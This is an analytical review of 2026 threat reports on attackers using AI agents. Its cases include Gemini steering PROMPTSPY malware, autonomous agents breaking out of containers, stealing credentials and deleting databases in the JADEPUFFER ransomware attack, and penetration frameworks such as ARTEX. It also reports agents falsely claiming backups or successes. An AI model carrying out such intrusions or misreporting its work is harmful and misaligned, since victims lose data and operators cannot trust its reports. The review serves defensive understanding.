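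News reports disagreed about what Google was confident of. O'Brien wrote that Google had found evidence that the criminals used a language model to discover the vulnerability. CyberScoop reported that GTIG was fairly confident that AI was used meaningfully throughout the process, but had "yet to determine" whether AI had also discovered the flaw. The word "support" may explain the difference. It could cover a model finding the flaw on its own, or a model explaining an unfamiliar file to a person who then spotted the mistake. Google can be confident that AI helped without knowing which of these happened. The headlines saying AI found the zero-day may be correct, but the published evidence doesn't establish that.

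A record of the criminals' conversations with the model would probably settle the matter. Google does not believe they used Gemini, and Quartz (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a company spokesperson ruled it out. Google is well placed to judge this because it can search its own records. It also told CyberScoop it was confident the model was not Mythos, which Anthropic had shared with only a limited number of companies and government agencies. If so, the criminals didn't need a model with such restricted access. Another provider may have the conversations, unless the criminals ran the model on their own computers.

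Hultquist told Axios that there are "probably many more" AI-made zero-days than Google can trace. This is a reasonable guess, because the criminals could have deleted the notes and the score in a few minutes, and the script would then have looked much more like human work. Investigators will tend to detect AI use only when criminals leave such traces, so neither Google nor anyone else can say how many AI-made zero-days there are.

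### The work left to people

On the published evidence, AI helped to find the vulnerability, subject to the doubts just described, and to write the exploit. People formed the partnership and planned the mass attack. They also had to obtain the login details and decide when to launch. Google did not report how they meant to get the login details. AI may have helped with some of this too, but Google reported nothing to suggest that software made any of those decisions.

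It is not clear how much of the work people did, even in the two steps where AI took part. One criminal might have given a model the tool's source code and received a finished exploit an hour later, or several might have spent weeks asking questions, discarding false leads and correcting the script. The clues in the code are consistent with both. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Insurance Business, Hultquist wrote that each new generation of models would reduce the need for "expert-developed harnesses", the software that specialists build around a model to direct its search. These criminals may have built one, which would have taken substantial human work.

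So the evidence doesn't show that any part of this operation was fully autonomous. That makes it less striking than GTG-1002, in which Claude worked for hours between approvals inside real networks. But it was more worrying in another way, because the criminals had a zero-day exploit for a popular product, while GTG-1002, by Anthropic's account, used only known techniques. Such an exploit can be used against many organisations, however much human help went into making it.

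The same report has a clearer example of attackers giving exploit work to AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) observed APT45, a North Korean military hacking group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities one after another and check whether exploits for them worked. A program presumably sent the prompts, since a person is unlikely to have typed so many by hand. GTIG judged that managing so many exploits would be impractical without AI. The vulnerabilities were already public, so APT45 did not have to find them. GTIG also described a suspected Chinese group using two ready-made agent frameworks, Hexstrike and Strix. Google discussed this practice again in its autumn reports.

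### PROMPTSPY and the next tap on the screen

The criminals with the zero-day used a model to prepare an attack, whereas PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, queries a model during an attack. ESET, a Slovak security company, discovered PROMPTSPY in February 2026, and Google examined it further in its May report.

PROMPTSPY disguises itself as an app with branding similar to that of the American bank Chase. The victim has to install it and let it read the screen and press buttons, a permission Android offers mainly for people with disabilities. It then tries to lock itself into the phone's list of recent apps, so that neither the user nor the system can easily close it. The taps needed to do this differ between manufacturers, so a fixed script that works on one phone may fail on another.

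The program gets around this by having Gemini choose each action. It hides its activity behind a loading screen and sends Gemini a goal and a text description of the display, including the position of each button. Gemini replies with an action, such as a tap or a swipe, and where to perform it. The program carries out the action and sends a description of the new screen, repeating the process until Gemini confirms that the app is locked. The developers also told the model to look for visible proof on the screen rather than guess that it had finished. This helps prevent false reports of success like those Claude gave the operators of GTG-1002.

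No attacker approves the individual taps, so PROMPTSPY is fully autonomous here, but only over a very short stretch. ESET found that the program used AI only to keep itself running, and that its main purpose was to give its operators remote control of the phone. People did the spying through this remote control, which let them watch the screen and tap and type as if they were holding the phone.

Google and ESET disagree about what else PROMPTSPY's AI component could do. ESET found that the model and its instructions were fixed in the code. Google Threat Intelligence Group pointed out that a separate part of the program supplied the goal, and concluded that the developers had probably designed the component for other tasks too. Google may be right about the design, but the only goal ESET published was to lock the app. So when Google calls PROMPTSPY a sign of a shift towards "autonomous attack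 orchestration", it is describing what such a program could become more than anything PROMPTSPY had done.

The program may not have done much. ESET had not detected it on any customer's device and thought it might be a proof of concept, though the company also found a website that had probably distributed it, apparently to people in Argentina. Hultquist told Help Net Security that similar malware was in circulation but was "mostly experimental".

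PROMPTSPY also depends on Google, because it cannot choose its next tap without Gemini's answers. Google has disabled the accounts and other resources connected with the program. The developers seem to have expected this kind of response, because the operators can send the program new Gemini access keys without reinstalling it on the victim's phone.

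## Reports from May to August 2026: agents work unattended once inside a network

On 10 May 2026, the day before Google published its report on the zero-day, an attacker broke into a server running Marimo, an open-source program for writing and running Python code in a web browser. About 69 minutes later, the attacker had copied a database from a different machine. Sysdig, a cloud security company, recorded the commands. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, called it the first AI-agent-driven intrusion that Sysdig had captured.

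Sysdig could see each command and when it arrived, but not the model, its instructions or anyone supervising it. It had to infer from the commands whether a person, a fixed script or a model was choosing them.

### From a notebook to a database

The attacker got in through a known flaw in Marimo that let anyone who could reach the server run commands on it without logging in. They searched the server and found two credentials for Amazon's cloud service. They used these to fetch a private key from an online store of secrets, then used the key to log in to a bastion server, a machine that controls access to an internal network. They opened eight short sessions on the bastion server, found a database password in a file and copied the database.

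| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | First connection to the Marimo server |
| 18:24:14 | Search for credentials begins |
| About 18:38 | Session on the Marimo server ends |
| 19:26:31 | First use of a stolen cloud credential |
| 19:30:30 | First login to the bastion server |
| 19:32:23 | Last request to the database |

Clark wrote that all this took under an hour, but the timestamps span almost 69 minutes, and the timeline is empty for 48 of them. In Sysdig's later *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026*, Morin (2026) argued that a person in the loop leaves noticeable breaks in an attack, while an agent working alone doesn't pause. By that test, somebody may have looked through the stolen credentials and decided what to do with them before the second part began, though a queue or a badly written program could also explain the delay. Morin described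 this same attack as having "no hesitation between steps", but that fits only the last few minutes.

Most of the evidence for an agent comes from the final 113 seconds, on the bastion server. The commands there included a note in Chinese meaning "see what else we can do". A script would not need such a note. A person might type one, but the commands around it arrived from six internet addresses, with a new block of commands roughly every ten seconds.

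The commands also seemed to be written so that a program could read their output. They put markers between results, cut off long results and discarded error messages. A person at a keyboard doesn't need the markers, and an ordinary script usually saves everything to a file, but a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Clark conceded that careful programmers use each of these techniques and based the argument on their appearing together.

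The attacker also used what they had just found. They used a database password from a file opened seconds earlier, and chose which secret to fetch from the cloud account 20 seconds after receiving a list of secrets. A script could do this too, if its author had foreseen what the files and lists would look like.

Clark also emphasized the names of the tables the attacker queried. They mostly matched those in Langflow, an open-source program for building applications around language models, although nothing on the server had identified the application that owned the database. Clark thought the model had guessed the names. But the attacker had requested a list of the tables 30 seconds before the largest of these queries, so the names may have come from that list. That would still fit an agent, which reads a result and acts on it, but it means the names need not have come from a model's general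 knowledge.

Altogether, this is good evidence that a model composed the commands on the bastion server as it went along. There is little evidence of this for the first 15 minutes on the Marimo server, and Clark claimed only that an agent drove the later part of the attack.

### Text that only a model would act on

Planting text is a more direct way to detect a model. Reworr and Volkov (2024) tried it on a decoy server in *LLM Agent Honeypot* and also measured how fast each visitor responded. In about three months, they recorded 8,130,731 break-in attempts and only eight potential AI agents.

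Sysdig ran a similar test during a second attack through Marimo, on 29 May. Clark (2026) explained in *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* that an error message from the server contained a planted reference to another address. The attacker's software read the message and sent a request to that address.

The agent then broke out of its container, the sealed-off environment in which the notebook program ran, and read passwords and keys belonging to the host machine. It also found an access token for Kubernetes, software that manages large groups of containers, and used it to copy the stored secrets, including database passwords and cloud keys. It chose each step after seeing the result of the one before. Clark wrote that the techniques were well known but that Sysdig had not previously seen an agent perform them.

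The planted text is stronger evidence than tidy formatting because it tests how the attacker's software responds to language. It does not show whether a person was approving the agent's actions. An agent that reads an error message, proposes a request and waits for a person to approve it would pass the same test, although at this speed the person would have had to approve requests very quickly.

### JADEPUFFER

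Sysdig published its best-known case on 1 July 2026, four and a half months before Google's report on exploit_agent. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack that Sysdig believed was the first in which an AI agent had carried out ransomware extortion "end-to-end". Ransomware attackers make a victim's data unreadable and demand money to restore it. Sysdig uses the name JADEPUFFER for the operator, and often for the agent as well.

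The attack began at a server running Langflow. A flaw in the software let anyone who could reach the server run code on it without logging in. In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had added the flaw to its list of those being used by attackers, so the server's operator had had more than a year to install the patch.

Once inside, the agent searched for cryptocurrency wallets, database passwords, and keys to AI services and cloud accounts. It copied Langflow's own database, looked for other services on the internal network and opened a file store that still had its default password. The file store returned data in a different format from the one the agent's code was written to read, so the agent rewrote the code. It also set the server to contact the attackers' machine every 30 minutes.

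The intended target was a separate production server, one used for an organisation's real work. It ran a MySQL database and Nacos, a program that stores settings for other programs. The agent logged in to the database with an administrator's password. It attacked Nacos in several ways at once, using a flaw from 2021 and a default security key that many owners never change. It also used its control of the database to create a Nacos administrator account for itself.

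The agent's first attempt to log in with that account failed at 19:34:36. Twelve seconds later it was testing two possible explanations at once. At 19:35:07, 31 seconds after the failure, it deleted the account and recreated it by a different method, and eleven seconds later it logged in. Clark thinks a missing helper program had left the stored password blank. The repair took 15 lines of code, and no person could read the error, find the cause and write that much working code in half a minute.

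The agent then encrypted all 1,342 configuration items in Nacos, deleted the originals and left a ransom note with a Bitcoin address and an email address. Two minutes later it added the exact number of items to its demand. It then began deleting entire databases. The agent wrote in a code comment that the data was already backed up to another server, but Clark found no evidence that anyone had copied it. Anthropic had similarly found Claude claiming successes it had not achieved.

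The 1,342 items could not be restored without the encryption key. The agent's code generated a random key and displayed it once, without saving it or sending it anywhere. Clark concluded that the victim could not recover the data even by paying. The agent reacted to errors, so it was evidently receiving its code's output, and a copy of the key may have survived in a session log, though the code contains no sign that anyone planned to look for it there.

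This was a serious mistake for an extortionist, because victims have little reason to pay a criminal who can't return their data. It is also modest evidence that nobody checked the code before it ran, or that whoever did was incompetent or indifferent. A competent criminal who checked it would probably have noticed that the key wasn't being saved or sent anywhere.

### How Sysdig ruled out a person and a script

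Clark gave four reasons for thinking that a model had run the attack. The first was that the code was full of comments about why each step was worthwhile and which databases offered the best return, and people don't annotate commands they will use only once. Like the notes in the zero-day script that Google found, these comments are evidence of who wrote the code. On their own, they would also be consistent with a person asking a chatbot for each command and pasting in the answer.

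The speed of the repairs makes that much less likely. A fixed script is also hard to credit, because each repair fitted the particular fault. For example, when the database refused a deletion because other data depended on it, the next command switched off the rule that had blocked it, repeated the deletion and switched the rule back on. A thorough programmer might have prepared for one or two of these faults, but the agent sent more than 600 different pieces of code, and Clark found the same pattern of failure and specific correction throughout.

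The third reason was again the agent's response to planted text. The agent read a passage that the target had presented to it and did something that made sense only if it had understood the words. Clark did not publish the passage or the response, so outsiders can't judge how conclusive the evidence was, but the method is sound and the 29 May report explains it.

The fourth was the Bitcoin address, which is a standard example in Bitcoin's technical documentation, so a model could have reproduced it from its training data. But the address also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, so the operator may have supplied it deliberately. Clark could not tell which explanation was right.

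The planted text also suggests that the Langflow server was a decoy. So does Clark's mention of a stolen file landing "inside the jail", a common term for an environment that keeps software contained. Clark didn't directly call the server a decoy. Clark described the production server as belonging to a victim, whom Sysdig has not named. Sysdig saw what happened on the production server through the code that the agent ran from the Langflow server.

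There is strong evidence that a model chose the individual actions, but less complete evidence that no person intervened between them. Clark published exact times for less than a minute of the attack, so nobody outside Sysdig can look for the breaks that Morin regards as the sign of a person. Clark also mentioned that the agent's response to planted text had recurred in sessions weeks apart, which left the operator plenty of time to read the results and change the instructions.

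### What people supplied

A few days after the report appeared, Clark described the human role more fully in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*. A person had "set up and pointed the operation", chosen the victim and provided the servers, including one for controlling the attack and another for stolen data. CyberScoop reported that the agent had not completed every step.

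The administrator's password for the production database matters most. Clark's report described its origin as unknown, because Sysdig never saw the agent steal it. CyberScoop took this to mean that a person had obtained it in an earlier break-in. That is the most likely explanation, particularly if the Langflow server was a decoy that held no real passwords. Moving from the first machine to the valuable one is often the hardest part of an intrusion, and here somebody seems to have told the agent which machine to target and given it the password.

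TechCrunch's coverage, excerpted in HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, argued that none of this contradicts Sysdig's original claim, which concerned the technical work. That is a fair reading of the body of the report, but "end-to-end" was a poor description of an operation in which a person picked the victim and probably supplied a password. By Sysdig's account, the attack was fully autonomous from the break-in at the Langflow server to the ransom note. Sysdig reported no human approvals like those GTG-1002's operators gave.

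A person only started the system, so the attack didn't need a human in the loop in the usual sense of the phrase, although ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* said it "still needed a human in the loop".

The security company Expel was less impressed by the operator. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), its analyst Aaron Walton described the lost key and the doubtful Bitcoin address as the work of an amateur, and complained that reports of the attack had forgotten the person behind it. Sysdig had not decided whether the address was a mistake, as Walton assumed, but the lost key supports his argument well enough. ZeroFox, another security company, judged that autonomous agents were producing unreliable code, likely to result in extortion demands that did not work.

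These criticisms don't make the attack less autonomous. If an amateur ran it, the agent must have supplied most of the skill, which is what worried Sysdig. But the agent's ability to carry out steps did little to achieve the operator's purpose, since it repaired a login in 31 seconds and then destroyed what it was supposed to sell back.

### ENCFORGE

In July the operator returned to the same Langflow server with better software. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes a program called ENCFORGE, which can encrypt about 180 types of file, including many that AI developers use, such as trained models and training data. Clark estimated that rebuilding one commercial model could cost between $75,000 and $500,000.

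ENCFORGE locks the encryption key with a second key. The attacker presumably keeps the matching part and could therefore restore a victim's files, which corrects the worst fault of the first attack. Sysdig could not tell whether a person or a model had written the program. The ransom note gave the same email address as in the first attack, which is good reason to think the operator had supplied the address then and the model had not invented it.

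The agent broke in through the same flaw and tried to download ENCFORGE from the attackers' server, but the download failed. For about the next five and a half minutes, the agent wrote and revised a series of scripts to get out of its container and run ENCFORGE on the host machine. Each version corrected a fault in the previous one. Clark regarded this as the same behavior as the 31-second repair, applied to a harder problem.

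The agent may also have been solving the wrong problem. Sysdig's researchers later found ENCFORGE on the attackers' server under a name that began with a dot. The agent had asked for it without the dot, and a request for that name returned an error. If the file had the same name during the attack, the agent could have solved the problem by adding the dot. Instead, it built an elaborate way to move a file that had apparently never arrived. Clark did not report that ENCFORGE had encrypted anything on the server.

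### An agent that chose its own targets

Unlike JADEPUFFER's operator, who chose a victim and left the intrusion to an agent, a Chinese-speaking hacker based in Zhuhai, China, let an agent choose the victims. The agent never broke into any of them. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, linked the hacker to attempts on more than 460 targets, some by an agent and some by hand. The agent combined DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, with Hermes Agent, an open-source agent framework, and received instructions through the messaging service Telegram.

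Unit 42 recovered the log of one session, from 7 May 2026. The agent found a recent Langflow vulnerability, downloaded a public exploit for it and located 84 Langflow servers through a search engine for internet-connected machines. One appeared vulnerable, but its settings blocked the exploit. The agent decided that Langflow was not worth more effort, compared ten families of software and settled on n8n, a program for automating office tasks. It chose n8n partly because one n8n vulnerability had the highest possible severity score and many programmers had bookmarked an exploit for it.

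The search engine listed 25,209 n8n servers in China. The agent sampled about 100, checked roughly 40 and found three with vulnerable versions. The exploit needed a web form that anyone could use without logging in, but all the forms the agent found required a login. The agent scanned more than 50 other servers without finding a suitable form, and the log ends there.

That log contains a single instruction, but UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* overstates the evidence by describing an operator who sent one message and "walked away". In its report, which RSOC dates to 30 July, Unit 42 wrote only that it could not recover any input after the first task. The agent's reasoning explains how it got from Langflow to n8n, so it probably made that decision unprompted, but nobody knows whether the operator was following along on Telegram.

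The hacker achieved all the confirmed successes manually, stealing data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix networking equipment and running commands on 11 Marimo servers. They also spent several days trying to exploit a Malaysian government body. The agent's most consequential act was to share the hacker's entire home directory when told to start a file server. Unit 42 found the directory, which included access keys, lists of targets and a log of the agent's attacks.

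Unit 42 argued that the agent had failed narrowly and would have compromised targets with weaker settings. It probably would have compromised some, but checking whether a target meets an exploit's requirements is a large part of an attacker's work, and the agent noticed the login requirement only after it had picked n8n. Unit 42 also credited the agent with doing hundreds of hours of analysis in minutes. That overstates the work, which consisted of surveying ten products and checking 40 servers, tasks that ordinary scanning tools had long made quick. Beyond what those tools did, the agent decided to give up on one product and try another.

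Another attacker achieved much more with agents while keeping more control over them. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case in which agents mapped a company's network, searched its code for passwords, took over its system for storing secrets and used the company's own AI services to continue the attack. This took under ten hours, and Unit 42 estimated that human specialists would normally need about two weeks. The attacker set the objectives, made the important decisions and had the agents write an 80-page report on the company's security failings. Some of what Unit 42 knows about the tools comes from the attacker's own statements during ransom negotiations, when the attacker had reason to exaggerate.

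### Guides for people to follow

People did more of the work in a campaign by UAT-10147, a Chinese-speaking criminal group that breaks into web servers to steal data and manipulate search engine results. Cisco's threat intelligence team, Talos, discovered the group in early 2026 and, according to ReversingLabs, published its findings on 20 August. Talos found an open directory on one of the group's servers with a list of about 170,000 web addresses of prospective targets. The group had divided the list into 17 files because scanning it all at once was too slow. Talos identified affected servers in five countries but did not give a total number of victims.

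The group used AI tools to write much of its working material. Cisco Talos found a guide to one method of attacking web servers that covered what the attacker needs beforehand, how to check that the exploit worked and what to do next. Separate scripts tested where the attacker could save files, installed malicious programs and sent information back. One section of the guide recorded details of an intrusion against a real organisation, so the group had used the method.

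The agent that attacked JADEPUFFER's target read each result and chose its next action, but here the AI tools explained to an attacker how to use the scripts, and the attacker could run them at any time. In some intrusions the group installed a webshell and then set up its malware by hand. The group had also installed PentestGPT, an AI framework for security testing, and used it to scan web servers and run exploits. Talos reported one successful break-in with PentestGPT but did not say how much direction the framework had needed.

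Cisco Talos concluded, with moderate to high confidence, that the group was moving from AI-assisted scripting towards "semi-autonomous offensive orchestration". Its evidence for "semi-autonomous" is mainly that AI tools helped test and correct exploits and record what worked. Talos did not publish logs that could be used to measure how long the tools ran unattended. Much of the campaign relied on ordinary scripts and years-old vulnerabilities.

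## Google's September and October 2026 reports: attackers take up ready-made agent frameworks

Google Threat Intelligence Group published its next quarterly tracker, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, on 8 September 2026. Its main case was a mass theft of credentials by AI agents that an attacker had set up in a victim's cloud account. The attacker assembled an agent framework in a few hours, while attackers in other cases Google reported that autumn downloaded ready-made ones.

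### Six hours in a victim's cloud account

The theft took place in the second quarter of 2026. A suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, the rented computers that ran its software, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*. From there, AI agents scanned for vulnerabilities and collected thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations. The traffic came from a legitimate company's addresses, which may have made it harder for defenders to recognise, CyberInsider noted.

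The attacker built the framework from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions, including playbooks, which are text files that told the agents how to do the work. The agents managed the scans, corrected errors and switched internet addresses. According to CyberInsider, Google considered the case significant because the agents had coordinated known hacking techniques so quickly and with so little help, although it saw no new technique.

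News reports differ on whether the attacker or the agents broke into the cloud account. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* says the agents also carried out the break-in. SiliconANGLE and CyberInsider report that the attacker broke in before assembling the framework, which is more plausible because the agents worked from inside the account.

ITPro reports that planning, building and carrying out the theft all took place within the six hours. That differs sharply from GTG-1002, where building the framework was the hardest part, according to Anthropic. But SiliconANGLE describes the playbooks as preconfigured, so someone may have written them before the six hours began, perhaps for an earlier theft.

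CyberInsider wrote that the agents did not need "continuous human input", which leaves room for occasional input. SiliconANGLE reported more specifically that the troubleshooting and changes of address ran without an operator. The theft was therefore probably fully autonomous, or close to it, from the first scan to the collection of credentials. A person had chosen the aim and, most likely, broken into the account. Somebody also had to use or sell the credentials afterwards, but Google's description of the case does not extend that far.

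Unattended agents are well suited to stealing credentials in bulk, because a mistake with one password matters little among thousands and software can catch it. Google also found a server running a platform called Recon, which could sort and validate more than 23,800 stolen secrets. Its files included instructions for agents and a store of accumulated knowledge.

### What Google had not yet seen

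Google said in its September report that it had not seen attackers use what CyberInsider's account calls "end-to-end autonomous zero-day discovery and exploitation pipelines" on real victims. Such a pipeline would find a zero-day, write an exploit for it and use the exploit, with no person directing any step.

An attack can be highly automated without the zero-day pipeline that Google said in September was still missing. JADEPUFFER's agent went from break-in to ransom note unattended, but it used known vulnerabilities. The criminals in Google's May report had a zero-day, but nobody has shown that their model worked alone. Even exploit_agent, which Google reported in November and described as new, started from patches, so the vulnerabilities it exploited were n-days.

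The September statement may also have been slightly out of date when it appeared, since SiliconANGLE dates the activity in the report to the second quarter. Google had seen one China-linked espionage group try to build an agent that would observe a target, reason about what to do and look for open services, but the group had not succeeded.

Google can also report only what it can see, and some attackers were becoming harder to monitor. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes UNC6508, a China-linked group that Google suspects of running its own AI model on cloud systems it had broken into. The model was open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, so no AI company had a record of what the group asked it to do. An attacker who built an autonomous zero-day pipeline this way could go unnoticed for some time.

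### How a testing framework divides the work

Security companies and hobbyists had published penetration-testing frameworks that anyone could use. ARTEX, which a developer using the pseudonym Autumn-27 released in July 2026, worried investigators most that autumn. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), an operator enters a target and an objective, a planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with security tools. The framework records systems, findings and progress in a graph that the agents share.

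Suppose a bicycle shop hires a tester to find out whether strangers can read its customers' orders. The tester enters the shop's address and that question, and the framework carries out the following steps without further input. The planner assigns one worker to list the shop's servers and another to find its login pages. The first worker finds eleven servers, one of them running an old program, and the framework adds this to the graph. Based on that entry, the planner assigns a third worker to test the old program for a known flaw. The test fails, the framework records the failure in the graph, and the planner turns to the login pages.

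The shared record makes the agents less likely to lose track of a long operation, a weakness that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had identified. Each worker needs to know only about its own task, and the planner can look up what the other agents have already tried.

This takes a lot of computation. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) cites a finding by CrowdStrike, an American security company, that ARTEX used about 1.4 billion input tokens for planning alone in one intrusion. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) No description of a network is that long, so the planner must have read much the same material repeatedly.

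Zealot, a research prototype that Unit 42 built to test AI attacks on cloud systems, also has a supervisor agent that directs the others. HexStrike AI instead connects to programs such as Claude Code, so the model in that program presumably does the planning. PentAGI has a web page where operators can follow the agents and see the attack drawn as a graph, but they can also close the page and leave the agents running.

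### Why testers' tools suit attackers

A penetration tester does much the same work as a criminal, but with the system owner's permission, usually in a contract. An agent framework has no reliable way to check that permission. ARTEX's developer said the tool was for authorised testing within defined scopes, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). But the operator enters the target, and can just as easily name a system they have no permission to test.

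ARTEX relies on outside AI models, which might refuse its requests. It can use Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and several Chinese models. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the attackers' installations that researchers examined. The FBI described them as capable, fairly cheap and without observable safeguards when the user presents the work as penetration testing. An attacker who uses one of them can skip most of the effort that GTG-1002's operators put into deceiving Claude.

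Autumn-27 took ARTEX down on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO remained available. In early November researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet. Cisco Talos found more than 700 reachable installations of PentAGI.

These are not counts of attackers. In *Inside Cairn*, Snorre (2026) reported on exposed control panels for another framework, Cairn, and judged more than 20 of them likely to be malicious. Snorre also found many apparently legitimate testing operations that had exposed their panels, potentially revealing their clients' weaknesses.

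Cost is not much of an obstacle either. Le Monde Informatique's *Artex* (2026) reported that AI use in some ARTEX campaigns cost up to $1,500. By 2 December, Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) was describing ARTEX and a similar framework, CyberStrikeAI, as key tools in attackers' operations.

### Which steps the frameworks automated

Google's earliest case of this kind, described in its May report, was a suspected Chinese group that used Hexstrike and Strix. According to CipherWatch (2026), a security news site, the group targeted Japanese technology companies and used automation to look for vulnerabilities and map the systems that an outsider could reach. Both steps come before a break-in.

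Attackers went much further with ARTEX. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October with advice for defenders, called the recent intrusions "highly-automated", a more cautious term than "autonomous". The FBI said attackers had begun using ARTEX by August, and listed automated steps from surveying a target to stealing its data. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access in under three hours. In one campaign, they stole personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, against customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service, they gained access to more than 2,250 further customer accounts.

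The FBI wrote that ARTEX needs minimal human interaction after the operator sets the objective. Some operators probably did more than the software requires. Trent describes the campaign that CrowdStrike investigated as "a human operator directing a hierarchy of agents" against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The agents changed course when something blocked them and avoided machines with security monitoring software. CrowdStrike attributed the campaign to VAPOR PANDA, a China-linked group.

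The campaign lasted 11 days, so the group targeted about 18 organisations a day. At GTG-1002's rate of four to six human decisions per target, it could have had to make as many as 110 decisions a day. Many targets would have needed fewer, because attacks that fail early don't need the later approvals. Even so, either several people were directing the attacks or they were approving much less than GTG-1002's operators did.

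Cisco Talos made a stronger claim on 13 November, three days before Google's report on exploit_agent, saying it had seen these frameworks fully automate "the attack chain". But in the same article, it expected future versions to autonomously move through networks, identify valuable data and steal it. It must therefore have meant a shorter chain, probably from surveying a target to the first actions after a break-in. The FBI's longer list doesn't contradict this, because it combines many campaigns and doesn't show that any one of them ran unattended from start to finish.

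Google reported the use of Cairn in November. Otto describes the activity as targeting an American aerospace organisation, while DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, calls it an intrusion. Otto does not describe the individual steps, but other investigations explain more about how Cairn works. According to Snorre, its operator supplies a target and an objective, and Cairn coordinates agents that investigate the target, look for weaknesses and try to break in.

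Those agents were fairly effective. Zorz's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that Chinese-speaking attackers gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 targets in the campaign described in Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026). GTG-1002 had succeeded against about four of thirty. The comparison is rough, because "access or data" may include minor successes and the targets were different, but the attackers with the downloaded framework don't seem to have been at a disadvantage. Arghire's *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (2026) counts at least three groups using Cairn, some of them to steal money.

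Otto names PentAGI alongside Cairn in describing Google's November findings, but does not report which steps PentAGI automated. The activity also targeted organisations across Asia. Anthropic wrote that frameworks like PentAGI effectively automate every step of an attack, but it was describing what the software offers, not how attackers used it in the activity Google found. Otto also mentions a China-linked group that was building its own automated attack framework, probably for espionage.

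### Anthropic's cases from the same months

Anthropic's September report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic could describe what people and agents each did more exactly than Google could, because it had the attackers' exchanges with Claude. Google lacked such records for most of its cases. In most of the operations Anthropic described, AI carried out the attack directly or coordinated it. None of the attackers used Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

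GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha, came closest to what Google had not yet seen. Two of the operators were undergraduates. The group's agents examined the software of network and security appliances, suggested possible vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and tested them on lab copies of the products, revising each exploit until it worked. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The agents continued this research while the operators were away.

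That is most of a zero-day pipeline, but it did not extend to attacking targets. The group kept the finished exploits in a private collection and attacked government organisations' appliances in a separate workflow. Anthropic also mentions intrusions that came out of "autonomous exploitation workflows", but does not make clear whether any of them used the new zero-days. The operators also took part in intrusions themselves, mainly against victims in China.

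The case of GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, is harder to reconcile with Google's statement. The criminal ran an open-source testing platform against companies' web applications. The platform's agents looked for vulnerabilities and tried to exploit them on live systems, and Anthropic wrote that they did so "without human supervision". By that description, the operation was fully autonomous from the search for vulnerabilities to the attempts to exploit them.

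A flaw in a company's own website that the company doesn't know about is literally a zero-day, although security specialists usually reserve the term for flaws in products with many users. If Google meant the narrower sense, its statement is compatible with Anthropic's case. Anthropic did not say how many break-ins the unattended agents achieved, so the agents may have attempted much more than they accomplished. The same criminal also used another system, in which a person prepared a file for each target before agents began work.

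A Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, used AI agents to check whether security products were detecting its malware and, if so, to alter and rebuild it until they no longer did. People intervened mainly to improve the agents' instructions. Claude also ran commands on victims' systems and moved through their networks, but under the group's direction. The work on the malware was more autonomous than the intrusions, perhaps because the agents could easily tell when they had succeeded.

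Anthropic linked some criminals who used Claude to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. They gave Claude broad goals and often did not understand the networks they were attacking. One of them took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which let a user stay signed in without a password, from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Agents did "nearly all of the work". The theft in Google's report was similar in what the agents took and how little the person needed to know.

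Google's autumn cases are consistent with Anthropic's finding that people still chose the targets and reviewed what to steal. But Anthropic used the word "autonomous" more freely than Google did, often for one workflow within an operation that people otherwise directed. Anthropic also selected its most notable cases and could see only attackers who used Claude, so it would have missed the ARTEX users who preferred DeepSeek.

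## Google's November 2026 finding: from a patch to an attack with no person in the loop

In the November edition of its tracker, subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had used a fully autonomous attack pipeline on real targets, which it had not seen ten weeks earlier, in September. The pipeline, a framework called exploit_agent, waits for software makers to release patches, works out what each patch repairs and attacks websites that haven't installed it.

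### A server left open

*Google a découvert des agents IA pirates* (Bayard, 2026) reports that the investigation began when Google's researchers found exploit_agent on a staging server that the attackers had mistakenly left open to the internet.

The attackers seem to have used the system's name first, although Otto writes that the researchers gave it that name. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, quotes a comment in a configuration file that labels the access keys for AI models "for auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)". The word "pilot" suggests a trial, so Google may have found an early version that the operators were still testing.

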